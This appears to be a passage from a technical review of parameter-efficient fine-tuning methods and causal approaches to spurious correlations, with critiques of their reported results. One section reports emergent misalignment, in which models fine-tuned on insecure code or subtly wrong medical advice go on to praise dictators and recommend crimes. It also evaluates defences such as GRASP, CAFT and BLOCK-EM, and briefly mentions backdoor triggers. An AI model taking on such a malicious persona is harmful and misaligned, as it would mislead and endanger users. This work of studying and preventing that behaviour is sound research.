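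A backdoor trigger is a spurious feature, but Liang and colleagues' results don't settle whether LoRA would also resist other spurious features. A trigger usually appears in a small share of the training examples, while a site name may go with the expected label in 90% of them. The useful examples are then the rare ones in which the cue is wrong. On the CFT benchmarks, the methods that fitted the training set more closely mostly did better after the shift. A model too simple to learn a rare trigger might also fail to learn from those rare examples, so resistance to backdoors could go with greater reliance on a common cue.

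### Deconfounded Causal Adaptation

*Deconfounded Causality-aware Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Problem-Solving Improvement of LLMs* (Wang, Li and Yao, 2024) was an early attempt to put a causal constraint inside an adapter. Its method, Deconfounded Causal Adaptation (DCA), modifies LLaMA-Adapter, a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method that trains ten extra vectors in each of LLaMA's upper layers. The model can attend to these vectors as if they were tokens, and a gate that starts at zero introduces their influence gradually.

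The idea came from a model that, after training on similar questions, could join the second-last letters of the words in "GALLEGOS MORAN" (giving "OA") but failed on "DAVENPORT MAGANA". Wang, Li and Yao compared its attention in the two cases. One of the adapter's vectors was linked mostly to the wording of the question when the model succeeded, but to fragments of the names, such as "AG" and "AN", when it failed. They saw similar patterns in many other cases and concluded that such malfunctioning units are the root cause of the mistake. The comparison shows only a correlation, so switching off the vector and rerunning the failed question would have been a stronger test.

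In their causal graph, the encoded question X has a general part, X_G, which concerns how to solve the problem, and a problem-specific part, X_S, such as the two names. X is a common cause that links both parts, so changing the names can disturb the method of solution. Intervening on X_G would cut the arrow from X to X_G and break the link.

To carry out this intervention, Wang, Li and Yao assume that whatever differs between training examples belongs to X_S and whatever they all share belongs to X_G. They then treat do(X_G) as equivalent to keeping X_G the same across examples, which gives the loss

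L = L_CE + α E_l[Var(X_G)]

L_CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Var(X_G) is the variance of X_G across examples, E_l averages it over the topmost L′ layers, and α, which they set to 1, weights the penalty. DCA assigns two of the ten vectors in each layer to X_G and leaves eight for X_S. It estimates X_G as what those two vectors contribute to the layer's attention output:

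X_G ≈ S₁V₁

Here S₁ contains the gated attention weights on the two vectors, and V₁ contains the values that those weights multiply.

### Does the penalty follow from the intervention?

Keeping X_G constant cuts the arrow, since a constant can't depend on the question. The developer also controls the network, so fixing a quantity inside it is a genuine intervention. But the argument from the graph requires only that X_G be independent of X_S, which is weaker than being constant. For example, X_G could differ between addition and subtraction word problems without depending on the names and numbers in each problem, yet the penalty would still discourage that difference. Penalizing variance only among problems with the same solution method would match the graph better, though someone would have to record the method.

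Wang, Li and Yao define the intervention as holding X_G invariant, but they warn that if α is too large, the part of the adapter that handles X_G might remain constant and encode no information. On the letter task, accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased α or the number of vectors assigned to X_G. They also found that the best number of layers to penalise depends on the data. They used 20 for the letter task, where every question has the same form, and only 3 for word problems. If the penalty simply implemented do(X_G), applying it more strictly should not make the model worse.

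V₁ comes from trained vectors and is the same for every question, so only the attention weights in S₁ can vary. If they stop varying, X_G becomes constant and the two vectors add a fixed amount to the layer's output. The penalty would also vanish if training shrank V₁ to zero, so that X_G contributed nothing. CFT's loss for C includes entropy terms to prevent this kind of collapse, but DCA depends on cross-entropy alone to keep X_G useful.

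For OOD accuracy, the bigger gap is that the penalty does not discourage the model from using spurious features that vary between inputs. If a model were trained this way to classify reviews, the penalty would discourage X_G from encoding a site name, because the name varies from review to review. The name would then fall under X_S, which has its own path to the answer, and nothing in the loss discourages the other eight vectors from using it. The penalty separates general information from specific information, but what is specific to a question or review includes both causes and spurious features.

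### What DCA gained

Wang, Li and Yao fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA on the letter task, multiple-choice questions about dates, and three sets of arithmetic problems:

| Dataset | LLaMA-Adapter | LoRA | DCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter concatenation | 75.3 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Date understanding | 78.3 | 82.6 | 84.7 |
| Math401 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 24.6 |
| AddSub | 83.6 | 83.3 | 86.3 |
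| Math10k | 30.2 | 30.8 | 35.3 |
| Average | 57.8 | 60.2 | 62.6 |

The reported number of trainable parameters is 1.2 million for DCA and LLaMA-Adapter and 4.2 million for LoRA. LLaMA-Adapter is the right baseline for the causal step because DCA differs from it only in the split and the penalty. DCA's average gain over LLaMA-Adapter is 4.8 points, about twice its gain over LoRA.

Wang, Li and Yao report only ordinary test scores, with none on shifted data, so their results don't show how much of any OOD loss DCA would recover. The letter task would have been easy to adapt, for example by training on common surnames and testing on random strings. They also give a single accuracy for each dataset, with no measure of variation between runs, and they set L′ separately for each dataset, an adjustment that LLaMA-Adapter doesn't have.

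Even if the gains are reliable, they may come from ordinary regularisation. The penalty restricts a fifth of the adapter, and many such restrictions can improve a model trained on limited data. Applying the same penalty to all ten vectors, or replacing two of them with trained constants, would help show whether the split into X_G and X_S matters.

### FVAE-LoRA

*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) introduces a method that also divides the information in an adapter, but with a label-driven rule instead of a variance penalty. Its aim is close to that of causal representation learning, in which a model learns internal features meant to correspond to the stable causes of the label and keeps them separate from features that change across domains.

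The method, FVAE-LoRA, uses a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder that reconstructs the input from that vector. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a probability distribution over latent vectors, and training keeps this distribution close to a fixed one, the prior.

A LoRA layer computes Wx + BAx. At rank 16, which all the experiments use, Ax is a list of 16 numbers. FVAE-LoRA replaces it with a latent vector z₁ of the same length, so the layer computes

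Wx + Bz₁

Another encoder computes a latent vector z₂ from the same input x. The decoder is trained to reconstruct x from both vectors, but only z₁ influences the model's answer. This is meant to make z₁ hold what the task requires and z₂ hold the rest. After training, the developer can discard z₂ and the decoder.

Training minimises the task loss minus a weighted sum of the following objective over the adapted layers:

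α E[log p(x|z₁,z₂)] − β D_KL(q(z₁|x) ‖ p₁) + δΓ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The β term keeps the distribution of z₁, written q(z₁|x), close to its prior p₁, with D_KL measuring the difference between them. The last term is the new one:

Γ = E[log p₂(z₂)] − E[log p₁(z₁)]

Here p₁, the prior for z₁, is a normal distribution centred at 0, and p₂, the prior for z₂, is centred at 1.5. Γ rewards z₂ for staying near 1.5 and z₁ for moving away from 0, whether or not the two vectors contain the same information. The paper describes Γ as a repulsive term that drives the two encoders apart, and supports this by splitting Γ into two parts that both include a measure of how well z₂ fits p₁. But this measure has opposite signs in the two parts, so it cancels when they are added.

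Some separation between z₁ and z₂ could still arise indirectly. The objective omits the usual reward for randomness in z₂, so z₂ can store fine details about the input with little penalty. The network can therefore reconstruct the input mostly from z₂, while the task loss shapes z₁.

This doesn't make z₁ causal. Minimising the task loss pushes z₁ to encode anything that predicts the label in training, which can include a site name, just as it does with Ax in an ordinary LoRA adapter. At most, the method filters out information irrelevant to the training labels.

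### Text results and image results

The text experiments use standard benchmarks without a distribution shift. With Llama-3-8B, FVAE-LoRA averaged 87.82% on seven commonsense reasoning tests, ten points more than plain LoRA. HiRA, another variant of LoRA, reached 87.40% without separate latent spaces, so most of that gain doesn't require them.

With RoBERTa on seven of the GLUE tests, FVAE-LoRA averaged 81.21, compared with 79.81 for LoRA and 80.67 for full fine-tuning. Two thirds of its lead over LoRA comes from WNLI, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other six, its average lead over LoRA is about half a point.

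All the tests of spurious correlations use images. Waterbirds pairs land birds and water birds with matching backgrounds in most training pictures. CelebA links hair colour with gender, and Animals links four kinds of animal with typical backgrounds. The table treats average accuracy as the ID score and worst-group accuracy as the OOD score, as for CCR:

| Image dataset | LoRA, average | FVAE-LoRA, average | LoRA, worst group | FVAE-LoRA, worst group | Share of the loss recovered |
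|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 88.20 | 89.55 | 54.79 | 62.00 | 22% |
| Waterbirds | 90.39 | 90.99 | 75.49 | 75.85 | 2% |
| CelebA | 96.09 | 95.77 | 40.00 | 43.33 | 6% |

FVAE-LoRA slightly widens the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 14.90 to 15.14 points, contrary to the paper's claim that it narrows the gap on every dataset. On all three datasets, the difference in worst-group accuracy between FVAE-LoRA and LoRA is smaller than the reported spread for at least one of them. On Animals, for instance, FVAE-LoRA leads by 7.2 points, but LoRA's score has a spread of 8.1.

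The paper tests the contribution of Γ only on ordinary image classification, where the full method averaged 89.53%, plain LoRA 87.39%, and a version with two latent vectors but no Γ 86.43%. Γ evidently helps the model learn the task. Running the same comparison on Waterbirds would show whether Γ also affects reliance on the background. The experiments do not establish whether FVAE-LoRA improves OOD accuracy on text.

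### Could CFT use a LoRA adapter?

DCA and FVAE-LoRA try to divide information within a single trained model. CFT compares the trained model with its frozen original, and a model trained with LoRA contains both. The frozen weights W remain in memory throughout training, so skipping the term BAx gives exactly the pretrained model. A developer could run each review through the network with the adapter off to get R0 and with it on to get R1, so CFT would need no second copy of the weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, this would save about 16 gigabytes of memory during training.

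This is an inference from how the two methods work. Yu and colleagues report no experiment with LoRA or any other PEFT method, and nobody appears to have published a LoRA version of CFT as of October 2026.

The memory saving is also a weaker reason to use LoRA, because a developer could delete the frozen copy even with full fine-tuning. R0 depends only on the text and the frozen weights, so the developer could first compute it once for each training review and store it. That would take about 25 megabytes for the 8,000 reviews in each of Yu and colleagues' training runs. The better reason to try LoRA is that it would make CFT practical on models much larger than BERT. Models such as Llama don't have BERT's marker at the start of the text, so the developer would have to take R0 and R1 from another position, perhaps the last token.

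Whether the two views would differ enough is harder to predict. LoRA starts with B at zero, so R0 and R1 start out identical, and a low rank or a small scaling factor might keep them close. With identical views, CFT is no better than standard fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues also expect CFT to fail if the views are badly misaligned. They suggest two warning signs of failure, heavy overlap between C and Φ and accuracy that falls with the shift much as it does under standard fine-tuning. An experiment could vary the rank, watch for both signs, and compare against plain LoRA at each rank. It should also include SWA, a strong baseline without a causal step.

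Wang, He and Ling's results suggest another risk, that CFT could remove what fine-tuning was supposed to teach. If LoRA creates new directions in the middle layers, and these carry through to R1, CFT's distance term will discourage C from using them because R0 lacks them. That would be useful if the directions encode a site name, but in the word-sense experiments, the new directions helped the model distinguish the senses. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a more selective approach, which is to find the spurious direction in a first LoRA run and project it out during a second.

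## Removing spurious directions during low-rank fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues describe the two-run approach, which they call GRASP, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. The first run is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and GRASP uses it to find the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. The second run starts over on the same data and blocks any change in those directions. This helps only if the strongest directions are the spurious ones.

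### Emergent misalignment as an out-of-distribution test

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour learned from narrow training data. The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48.

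Here the ID score is how well the model does the task it was trained for, and the OOD test is how it behaves on unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain the failure with a causal graph. The intent of whoever curated the data, C, determines both the task T (writing insecure code) and a persona S (a malicious programmer). Every training example contains both, so the data can't show the model which one to learn. For any prompt x, the model's answer y is a mixture over personas p:

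P(y|x) = Σ_p P(y|x,p) P(p|x)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, even a child's question that would normally get a teacher's voice.

Their main evidence is a control by Betley and colleagues, who kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, and found that most of the misalignment disappeared. This comes close to an experiment on C, because it changes the intent and keeps the task. But Nadaf did not see the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, where 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction at the first training step.

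### How a shortcut can dominate the update

Each training example i produces a gradient g_i, a matrix of the same shape as the weight matrix it would change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that it has a shortcut part and a task part:

g_i = α_i u_S v_Sᵀ + (μ_T + ξ_i)

In the shortcut part, v_S is the pattern in the layer's input that triggers the persona, and u_S is the change in the layer's output that expresses the persona. Both are the same for every example, and only the positive strength α_i varies. The task part consists of an average, μ_T, and a deviation, ξ_i, that averages to zero.

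They treat the LoRA update as proportional to the sum of these gradients. Over N examples, with ᾱ as the average strength of the shortcut, the sum is

N ᾱ u_S v_Sᵀ + N μ_T + Σ_i ξ_i

The deviations partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of N. The task average doesn't cancel, but it may spread over many directions, whereas the persona has all its strength in one. Insecure code, for instance, includes database injection, memory overflows and passwords written into the program. If the task spreads evenly over r directions, its strength in each is ‖μ_T‖/√r, where ‖μ_T‖ is its overall size.

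GRASP finds the strongest direction by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into input-output pairs and ranks them by strength. If u₁ and v₁ are the top pair, then under these assumptions

|u₁·u_S| |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ_T‖/(ᾱ√r) − (a term that shrinks as N grows)

A value of 1 means a perfect match. If the persona is five times as strong as the task average and the task spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9 for large N. The theorem therefore requires that the shortcut be the same in every example, that the task have many parts, and that the shortcut be much stronger than the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify the last condition by arguing that the pretrained model predicts a spurious link poorly, which produces large gradients.

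Their measurements suggest that the guarantee is weak in practice. On average, the strongest direction was 2.3 times as strong as the next one for a dataset of bad medical advice, and 2.8 times for a dataset of mostly right-leaning posts about finance. If we take these ratios as rough estimates of ᾱ√r/‖μ_T‖, the theorem guarantees a match of only about 0.13 and 0.29, respectively. These are worst-case values, so the true match could be much better. The theorem also simplifies LoRA training, in which gradients change as the model learns and the low rank of BA limits which sums it can represent.

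### Projection in two dimensions

Suppose a review classifier has one weight for the opinion in a review and one for the site, and its weights before fine-tuning are (5, 2). The average gradient step is (3, 4), so ordinary training would move the weights to (8, 6). If the developer knows that the spurious direction is (0, 1), projection works like this:

1. Measure how far the step goes in that direction: 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4.
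2. Subtract that amount: (3, 4) − 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 0).
3. Apply the remaining step, which gives weights of (8, 2).

The model learns more about opinions and keeps what it already knew about sites, which it might need for another purpose. This is what Gilligan-Lee and colleagues mean by removing the correlation and not the concept. For a weight matrix with gradient g, GRASP makes the same subtraction:

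g ← g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ

In their analysis, the projection removes nearly all of the shortcut and at most about 1/√r of the task. The optimiser rescales each gradient after the projection, so it could reintroduce some of the blocked change. They checked for this on the medical dataset, where the share of the update in the blocked direction fell from 0.72 to 0.015.

But GRASP isn't given the site direction. It removes the strongest direction in the update, here (0.6, 0.8), which is a mixture of opinion and site. This leaves (3, 4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0), so the model learns nothing from the average step. The same problem could arise in the output layer of a real sentiment classifier. Opinion and site both push the output towards "positive" or "negative", so their average gradients share an output direction and add up to a single input-output pair. The task then lacks the many parts that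 the theorem requires. So it is unclear whether GRASP would help on the Amazon and Yelp benchmarks used for CFT. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested it only on models that write free text.

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in July 2025, makes a similar subtraction from the model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. If d is a direction of length 1 for an unwanted concept, each activation h becomes

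h ← h − (h·d)d

An activation of (5, 2) becomes (5, 0), so during training the later layers receive no information about the site, not even what the model knew before fine-tuning. CAFT finds directions by comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one, and needs labels to identify which of them represent unwanted concepts. One version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation. Another uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents activations with many features, few of which are active at once.

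### GRASP and CAFT compared

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on the insecure code. The task score is the percentage of vulnerable completions on 1,000 held-out coding prompts, so a higher score means the model learned the task better. They measured misalignment on 800 answers, 100 for each of eight general questions. They also tried a version of GRASP that takes its direction from activations, using answers that a judge had labelled as aligned or misaligned.

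| Method | Task score (ID) | Misaligned, coherent answers only (OOD) | Misaligned, all answers (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 93.9 | 4.0% | 59.1% |
| CAFT with PCA | 84.8 | 0.5% | – |
| CAFT with an SAE | 87.3 | 2.4% | – |
| Labelled direction, 1 pass through the data | 78.8 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Labelled direction, 2 passes | 93.6 | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 86.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 92.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

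GRASP removes all the measured misalignment and, after three passes, keeps 98% of plain LoRA's task score. This task-score comparison is uneven because plain LoRA had only about two passes. After two passes, GRASP has a lower task score than CAFT with an SAE, but also less misalignment. The model already scored 39.9 on the task before any fine-tuning.

The other two experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first trains it on 7,049 chats with subtly wrong medical advice, and the score from 0 to 5 measures how well it imitates that advice. The second trains it on 3,407 Reddit posts about finance, 70% of them right-leaning, and the score measures the financial substance of its answers. "Activation projection" in the table means CAFT's kind of intervention using GRASP's unlabelled directions.

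| Method | Medical score (ID) | Misaligned answers (OOD) | Finance score (ID) | Right-leaning answers on other political topics (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 1.69 | 0.336 |
| Plain LoRA | 2.28 | 2.7% | 0.77 | 0.473 |
| Activation projection in training | 2.85 | 1.3% | 0.87 | 0.459 |
| Activation projection at inference only | 1.18 | 0.3% | 0.82 | 0.416 |
| GRASP | 2.28 | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.397 |

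On the medical data, GRASP gives fewer misaligned answers than activation projection applied during training (roughly 4 versus 10 out of 800), but it also has a lower task score. Projection at inference has the lowest misalignment rate, partly because the model refused to answer 65 of the questions.

On the political data, GRASP reverses 55% of the rightward drift. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also count its finance score as an improvement, but it is an improvement only over plain LoRA. Fine-tuning lowered the score with every method, from 1.69 to 0.99 at best. A method that learned less from the posts would also reduce the drift and score higher on finance than plain LoRA, so this experiment is weak evidence that GRASP separates the task from the shortcut. The coding experiment is better evidence because the model learned the task and showed no misalignment.

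### Does the misalignment stay away?

Nadaf tested both kinds of projection on Qwen2.5-14B and included a control with random directions, which the GRASP experiments lack. Nadaf had the original model process identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in its activations to find a small set of persona directions. Projecting these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%.

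The model also stopped doing the task, and its score for giving bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to 0. This score comes from the same judge's alignment rating, so any method that made the model better behaved everywhere would lower it. Nadaf therefore couldn't tell whether the projection had removed misalignment specifically or the model's general ability to play a bad character.

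Projecting the same directions out of the gradients had no effect (26.6%, against 26.7% without it). GRASP got different results, possibly because it takes its directions from the weight update, while Nadaf took these from activations. The labelled version of GRASP also used activations, and some of its misalignment returned in the second pass. Directions found in activations may not reliably identify which weight changes matter.

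Nadaf's results give only limited support for using weight updates instead. In another experiment, blocking eight directions taken from the weight updates of misaligned models lowered the rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%. This is the closest thing here to an independent test of GRASP's idea, but it isn't a replication, because the directions came from fine-tuning other models rather than from a first run on the same data.

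In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a penalty instead of a projection. With a sparse autoencoder, they found 20 features of Llama-3.1-8B that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned model less misaligned when weakened. The penalty applies only when fine-tuning pushes one of these features further towards misalignment than in a frozen copy of the model. Averaged over six datasets, it reduced misalignment by 93% and task performance by about 4%.

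Misalignment gradually returned with more passes through the data, though, even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could produce misalignment, and penalising those as well kept the rate lower. The model had apparently learned to use directions that the penalty didn't cover. GRASP could fail in the same way, since it blocks only one direction in each matrix, but its misalignment rate was still zero after three passes, the longest run that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report.

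Simpler methods also reduce emergent misalignment, and GRASP's tables don't include them. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), stopping training early avoided 71% of the cases while keeping at least 90% of task performance. CAFT had a better trade-off but needed interpretability work for each model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared several defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) and got the best overall results by mixing ordinary, harmless examples into the training data. They chose examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs also prevented misalignment but made some harmless tasks harder to learn.

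### What is causal about these methods

GRASP's proofs rely on the assumed form of the gradients and on results about singular values, not on its causal graph, which explains why a task and a persona might occur together in the data. GRASP has no counterpart to the front-door formula. Its theorem identifies a direction in a matrix, and calling that direction spurious is a further assumption.

CAFT and Nadaf's activation experiments set part of an activation to zero, which is an intervention inside the network, like holding X_G constant in DCA. Such an experiment can show that a direction affects the model's answers. Nadaf's evidence for such an effect is fairly strong, because adding the persona directions to the original model also raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. But this doesn't show that the direction is spurious for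 the task, since a direction for the opinion in a review would pass the same test.

### Who decides what is spurious

CAFT uses labels to decide which directions to remove. Ustaomeroglu and Qu rely on a model already known to be misaligned and a judge that can recognise its answers. GRASP needs none of these and instead treats the strongest direction as the spurious one. If a company fine-tuned a model on varied support questions answered in the company's own unusual style, that style could be the strongest direction, and GRASP would block what the company wanted the model to learn.

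Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't apply when the link is unsurprising, and they suggest inspecting the direction before removing it. But the house style might be both surprising and wanted. The algorithm also returns a strongest direction for every matrix, even when the theorem doesn't apply. A developer who inspects that direction has to know what an unwanted one would look like, but GRASP was designed to work without that knowledge.

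*FiLoRA*, by Chung, Han and colleagues, leaves the decision to the user and permanently removes nothing. It divides the LoRA update into groups for kinds of evidence, such as meaning, visual appearance, sound and background. A small network reads an instruction, such as one to ignore visual appearance, and sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each group:

W′ = W + Σ_k gate_k(instruction) B_kA_k

The groups acquire their roles through training. The model learns from the true labels when an instruction favours relevant evidence, and from substitute labels when the instruction favours spurious evidence. Another model produced the substitute labels from restricted cues, such as the colours and lettering of a film poster. They match the true labels in 68% of cases for films and in about 60% for two sets of acted emotional speech. A further test used image captions, so the experiments cover images,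 sound and video as well as text.

Chung and colleagues use two main measures. Gate modulation range is the average change in a gate between an instruction to use a group and one to ignore it. For films, it was 0.42 for relevant groups and 0.47 for spurious ones. Training can include a term that rewards moving the gates as intended, so these figures partly confirm that the training worked. Reliance sensitivity is the average size of the change in the log-probability of the correct answer per unit change in a gate:

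| Instruction | Sensitivity to relevant groups | Sensitivity to spurious groups |
|---|---|---|
| Use relevant evidence | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore relevant evidence | 0.069 | 0.153 |

The instructions shift the model's reliance in the intended direction, but only modestly. At a sensitivity of 0.184, moving a gate by 0.1 changes the probability of the correct answer by less than 2% of its value. Grouping also matters, since sensitivity to relevant groups was 2.47 times that to spurious ones when groups were based on meaning, compared with 1.08 times when they were random.

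Both measures concern the gates, not the evidence. A gate named "visual appearance" could control a group that also responds to the plot, and reliance sensitivity wouldn't reveal it. Removing the spurious features from the input is a more direct test, and it changed FiLoRA's predictions less than those of plain LoRA or full fine-tuning. Chung and colleagues show these results in charts of stability and declining accuracy, but give no table of ID and OOD scores from which to calculate the share of the loss recovered.

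## Independent tests of causal predictors and robust fine-tuning

Most of the gains reported so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Independent tests of IRM by Dranker and colleagues and of edited data by Huang and colleagues found small gains or none. Broader comparisons have had similar results. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) write in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that standard training frequently beats methods based on causal invariance on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the training data usually don't reveal which features are stable, and that a predictor restricted to stable features may have little predictive power.

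### Causal features against all features

The second reason is easiest to test on tables of data, because researchers can judge from the scientific literature whether each named feature causes the outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran this test on 16 classification tasks, such as predicting a person's income, vote, diabetes diagnosis or death in hospital. Each task has a natural shift. For income, the OOD data come from New England and the training data from the rest of the United States.

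They sorted the features of each task by these rules:

| Group | Rule | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, sex, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them | Obesity, diet, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease |

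For diabetes, this left 4 causal features out of 25. Nastl and Hardt then trained up to 23 kinds of model on each set of features, tried 50 settings for each kind, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out ID data.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the best ID and OOD accuracy, up to error bars. The arguably causal set also matched or beat the smaller causal set every time. The differences vary a lot in size between tasks, with OOD accuracy in Nastl and Hardt's charts ranging over roughly 20 percentage points for income but only about one for diabetes.

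Causal features didn't reduce the loss of accuracy under a shift either. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In seven of the 16 tasks, models using causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome.

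On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four other causal training methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones raised OOD accuracy.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task, in case they had sorted some features wrongly. Almost none beat the full set. The few exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tests, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

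### Why a stable spurious feature helps

A feature that doesn't determine the label can still raise OOD accuracy. Suppose, for example, that 80% of reviews express a clear opinion, and a classifier always labels these correctly. The other 20% are unclear ("It came on Tuesday"), and half of those are positive. A classifier that uses only the opinion has to guess on the unclear reviews, so its accuracy is 80% + 10% = 90% in every domain.

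A second classifier also reads the clear reviews correctly but uses the site name to decide the unclear ones. If the cue agreement rate is 90%, it gets 18 of every 20 unclear reviews right, for a total of 98%. The table shows what happens at other agreement rates, and what happens if only 20% of reviews are clear:

| Cue agreement rate | 80% clear, opinion only | 80% clear, opinion and site | 20% clear, opinion only | 20% clear, opinion and site |
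|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 90% | 98% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 90% | 94% | 60% | 76% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 60% | 28% |

Even if the new domain differs from the old one in products, vocabulary and review length, the classifier that uses the site name does better than the one that ignores it, as long as the site name still agrees with the label more than half the time.

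The weaker the causal evidence, the more a spurious feature can help or hurt accuracy. Nastl and Hardt's tabular data resemble the right-hand columns, since education, sex and smoking history predict diabetes only weakly. Text is usually closer to the left-hand columns because a review's sentiment is mostly clear from its words. A causal method for text should therefore lose less ID accuracy than a causal predictor for tabular data. Consistent with this, CFT stayed within a point of standard fine-tuning on ID data.

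But the second classifier in this example is ideal because it uses the site name only when the opinion is unclear. The CFT benchmarks showed that fine-tuned models also rely on such cues when the opinion is clear, so they lose far more than the eight points in the table after a reversal.

Another difference is that nobody can list the features of a text and sort them into causes and effects of the label. If the label comes before the text, as it may with star ratings, a predictor restricted to causes of the label would have no features to use. Nastl and Hardt's result for anti-causal features gives a reason not to discard features just because they are effects.

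### Were the causal features really causal?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied to Nastl and Hardt. They looked at the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and all-features predictors, and found that many features labelled causal had the least stable relationship with the outcome. In the income task these included race and place of birth. Many non-causal features hardly shifted, so a model with access to them unsurprisingly did better.

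They illustrate the point with simulated data from the equation

y = ax + s b·r + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and s sets how r relates to the outcome. In the training data, s = 1. A linear model that uses all the features predicts better than a model that uses only x if s stays at 1 in the test data, but worse if s becomes −1.

The equation also shows how much stability is enough. Suppose there is one non-causal feature, a and b are both 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The full model's mean squared error is then 1 + (1 − s)², and the causal model's is 1 + s². The full model is better whenever s is above one half, so r can lose almost half of its link with the outcome and still be worth using. (Strictly, r helps to generate y in this equation, which makes it a second cause with a changing effect rather than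 a spurious feature. The arithmetic is the same.)

Machlanski and colleagues infer that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some features or missed hidden confounders. A feature can also be causal but unstable if its effect differs between places. For example, discrimination by race may lower earnings more in one region than in another. Nastl and Hardt mention research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

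Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner to decide which features were causal. If their labels were wrong, the study is a weaker test of the theory, but this doesn't help developers much, because few would label features more accurately. Labels are even harder to check for a language model, because a learned feature such as CFT's C has no name to look up in the literature.

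### Mild and severe shifts

The other main reply is that causal predictors are meant for large shifts, and the benchmarks contain small ones. Nastl and Hardt accept the first point. In their own simulations, causal features gave the best OOD accuracy only when the shift was strong. But they dispute how often shifts that strong occur in real data.

Evidence from medicine partly supports the reply. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested domain generalization methods on medical data with planted cues. The methods achieved significant gains over standard training only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In that case, standard training did worse than chance once the cue flipped, which left a lot of room for improvement. Even so, the methods remained far below what a model achieved on data without the cue.

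Many image benchmarks never reverse a correlation that a model could have learned in training. According to *Spawrious* (2023), one satellite-image benchmark tests models on pictures taken several years after the training pictures but includes no such reversal. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label, does include one. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), existing methods scored well on the domains where colour agreed with the label 90% or 80% of the time and badly where the link was reversed. When the researchers added a second domain with a reversed link, the worst score came much closer to the typical one. Including reversed examples in the training data may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

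Some real shifts are severe. Nastl and Hardt describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. Hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on these records would learn that asthma predicts a lower risk of death. If doctors used it to send asthma patients home, those patients would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

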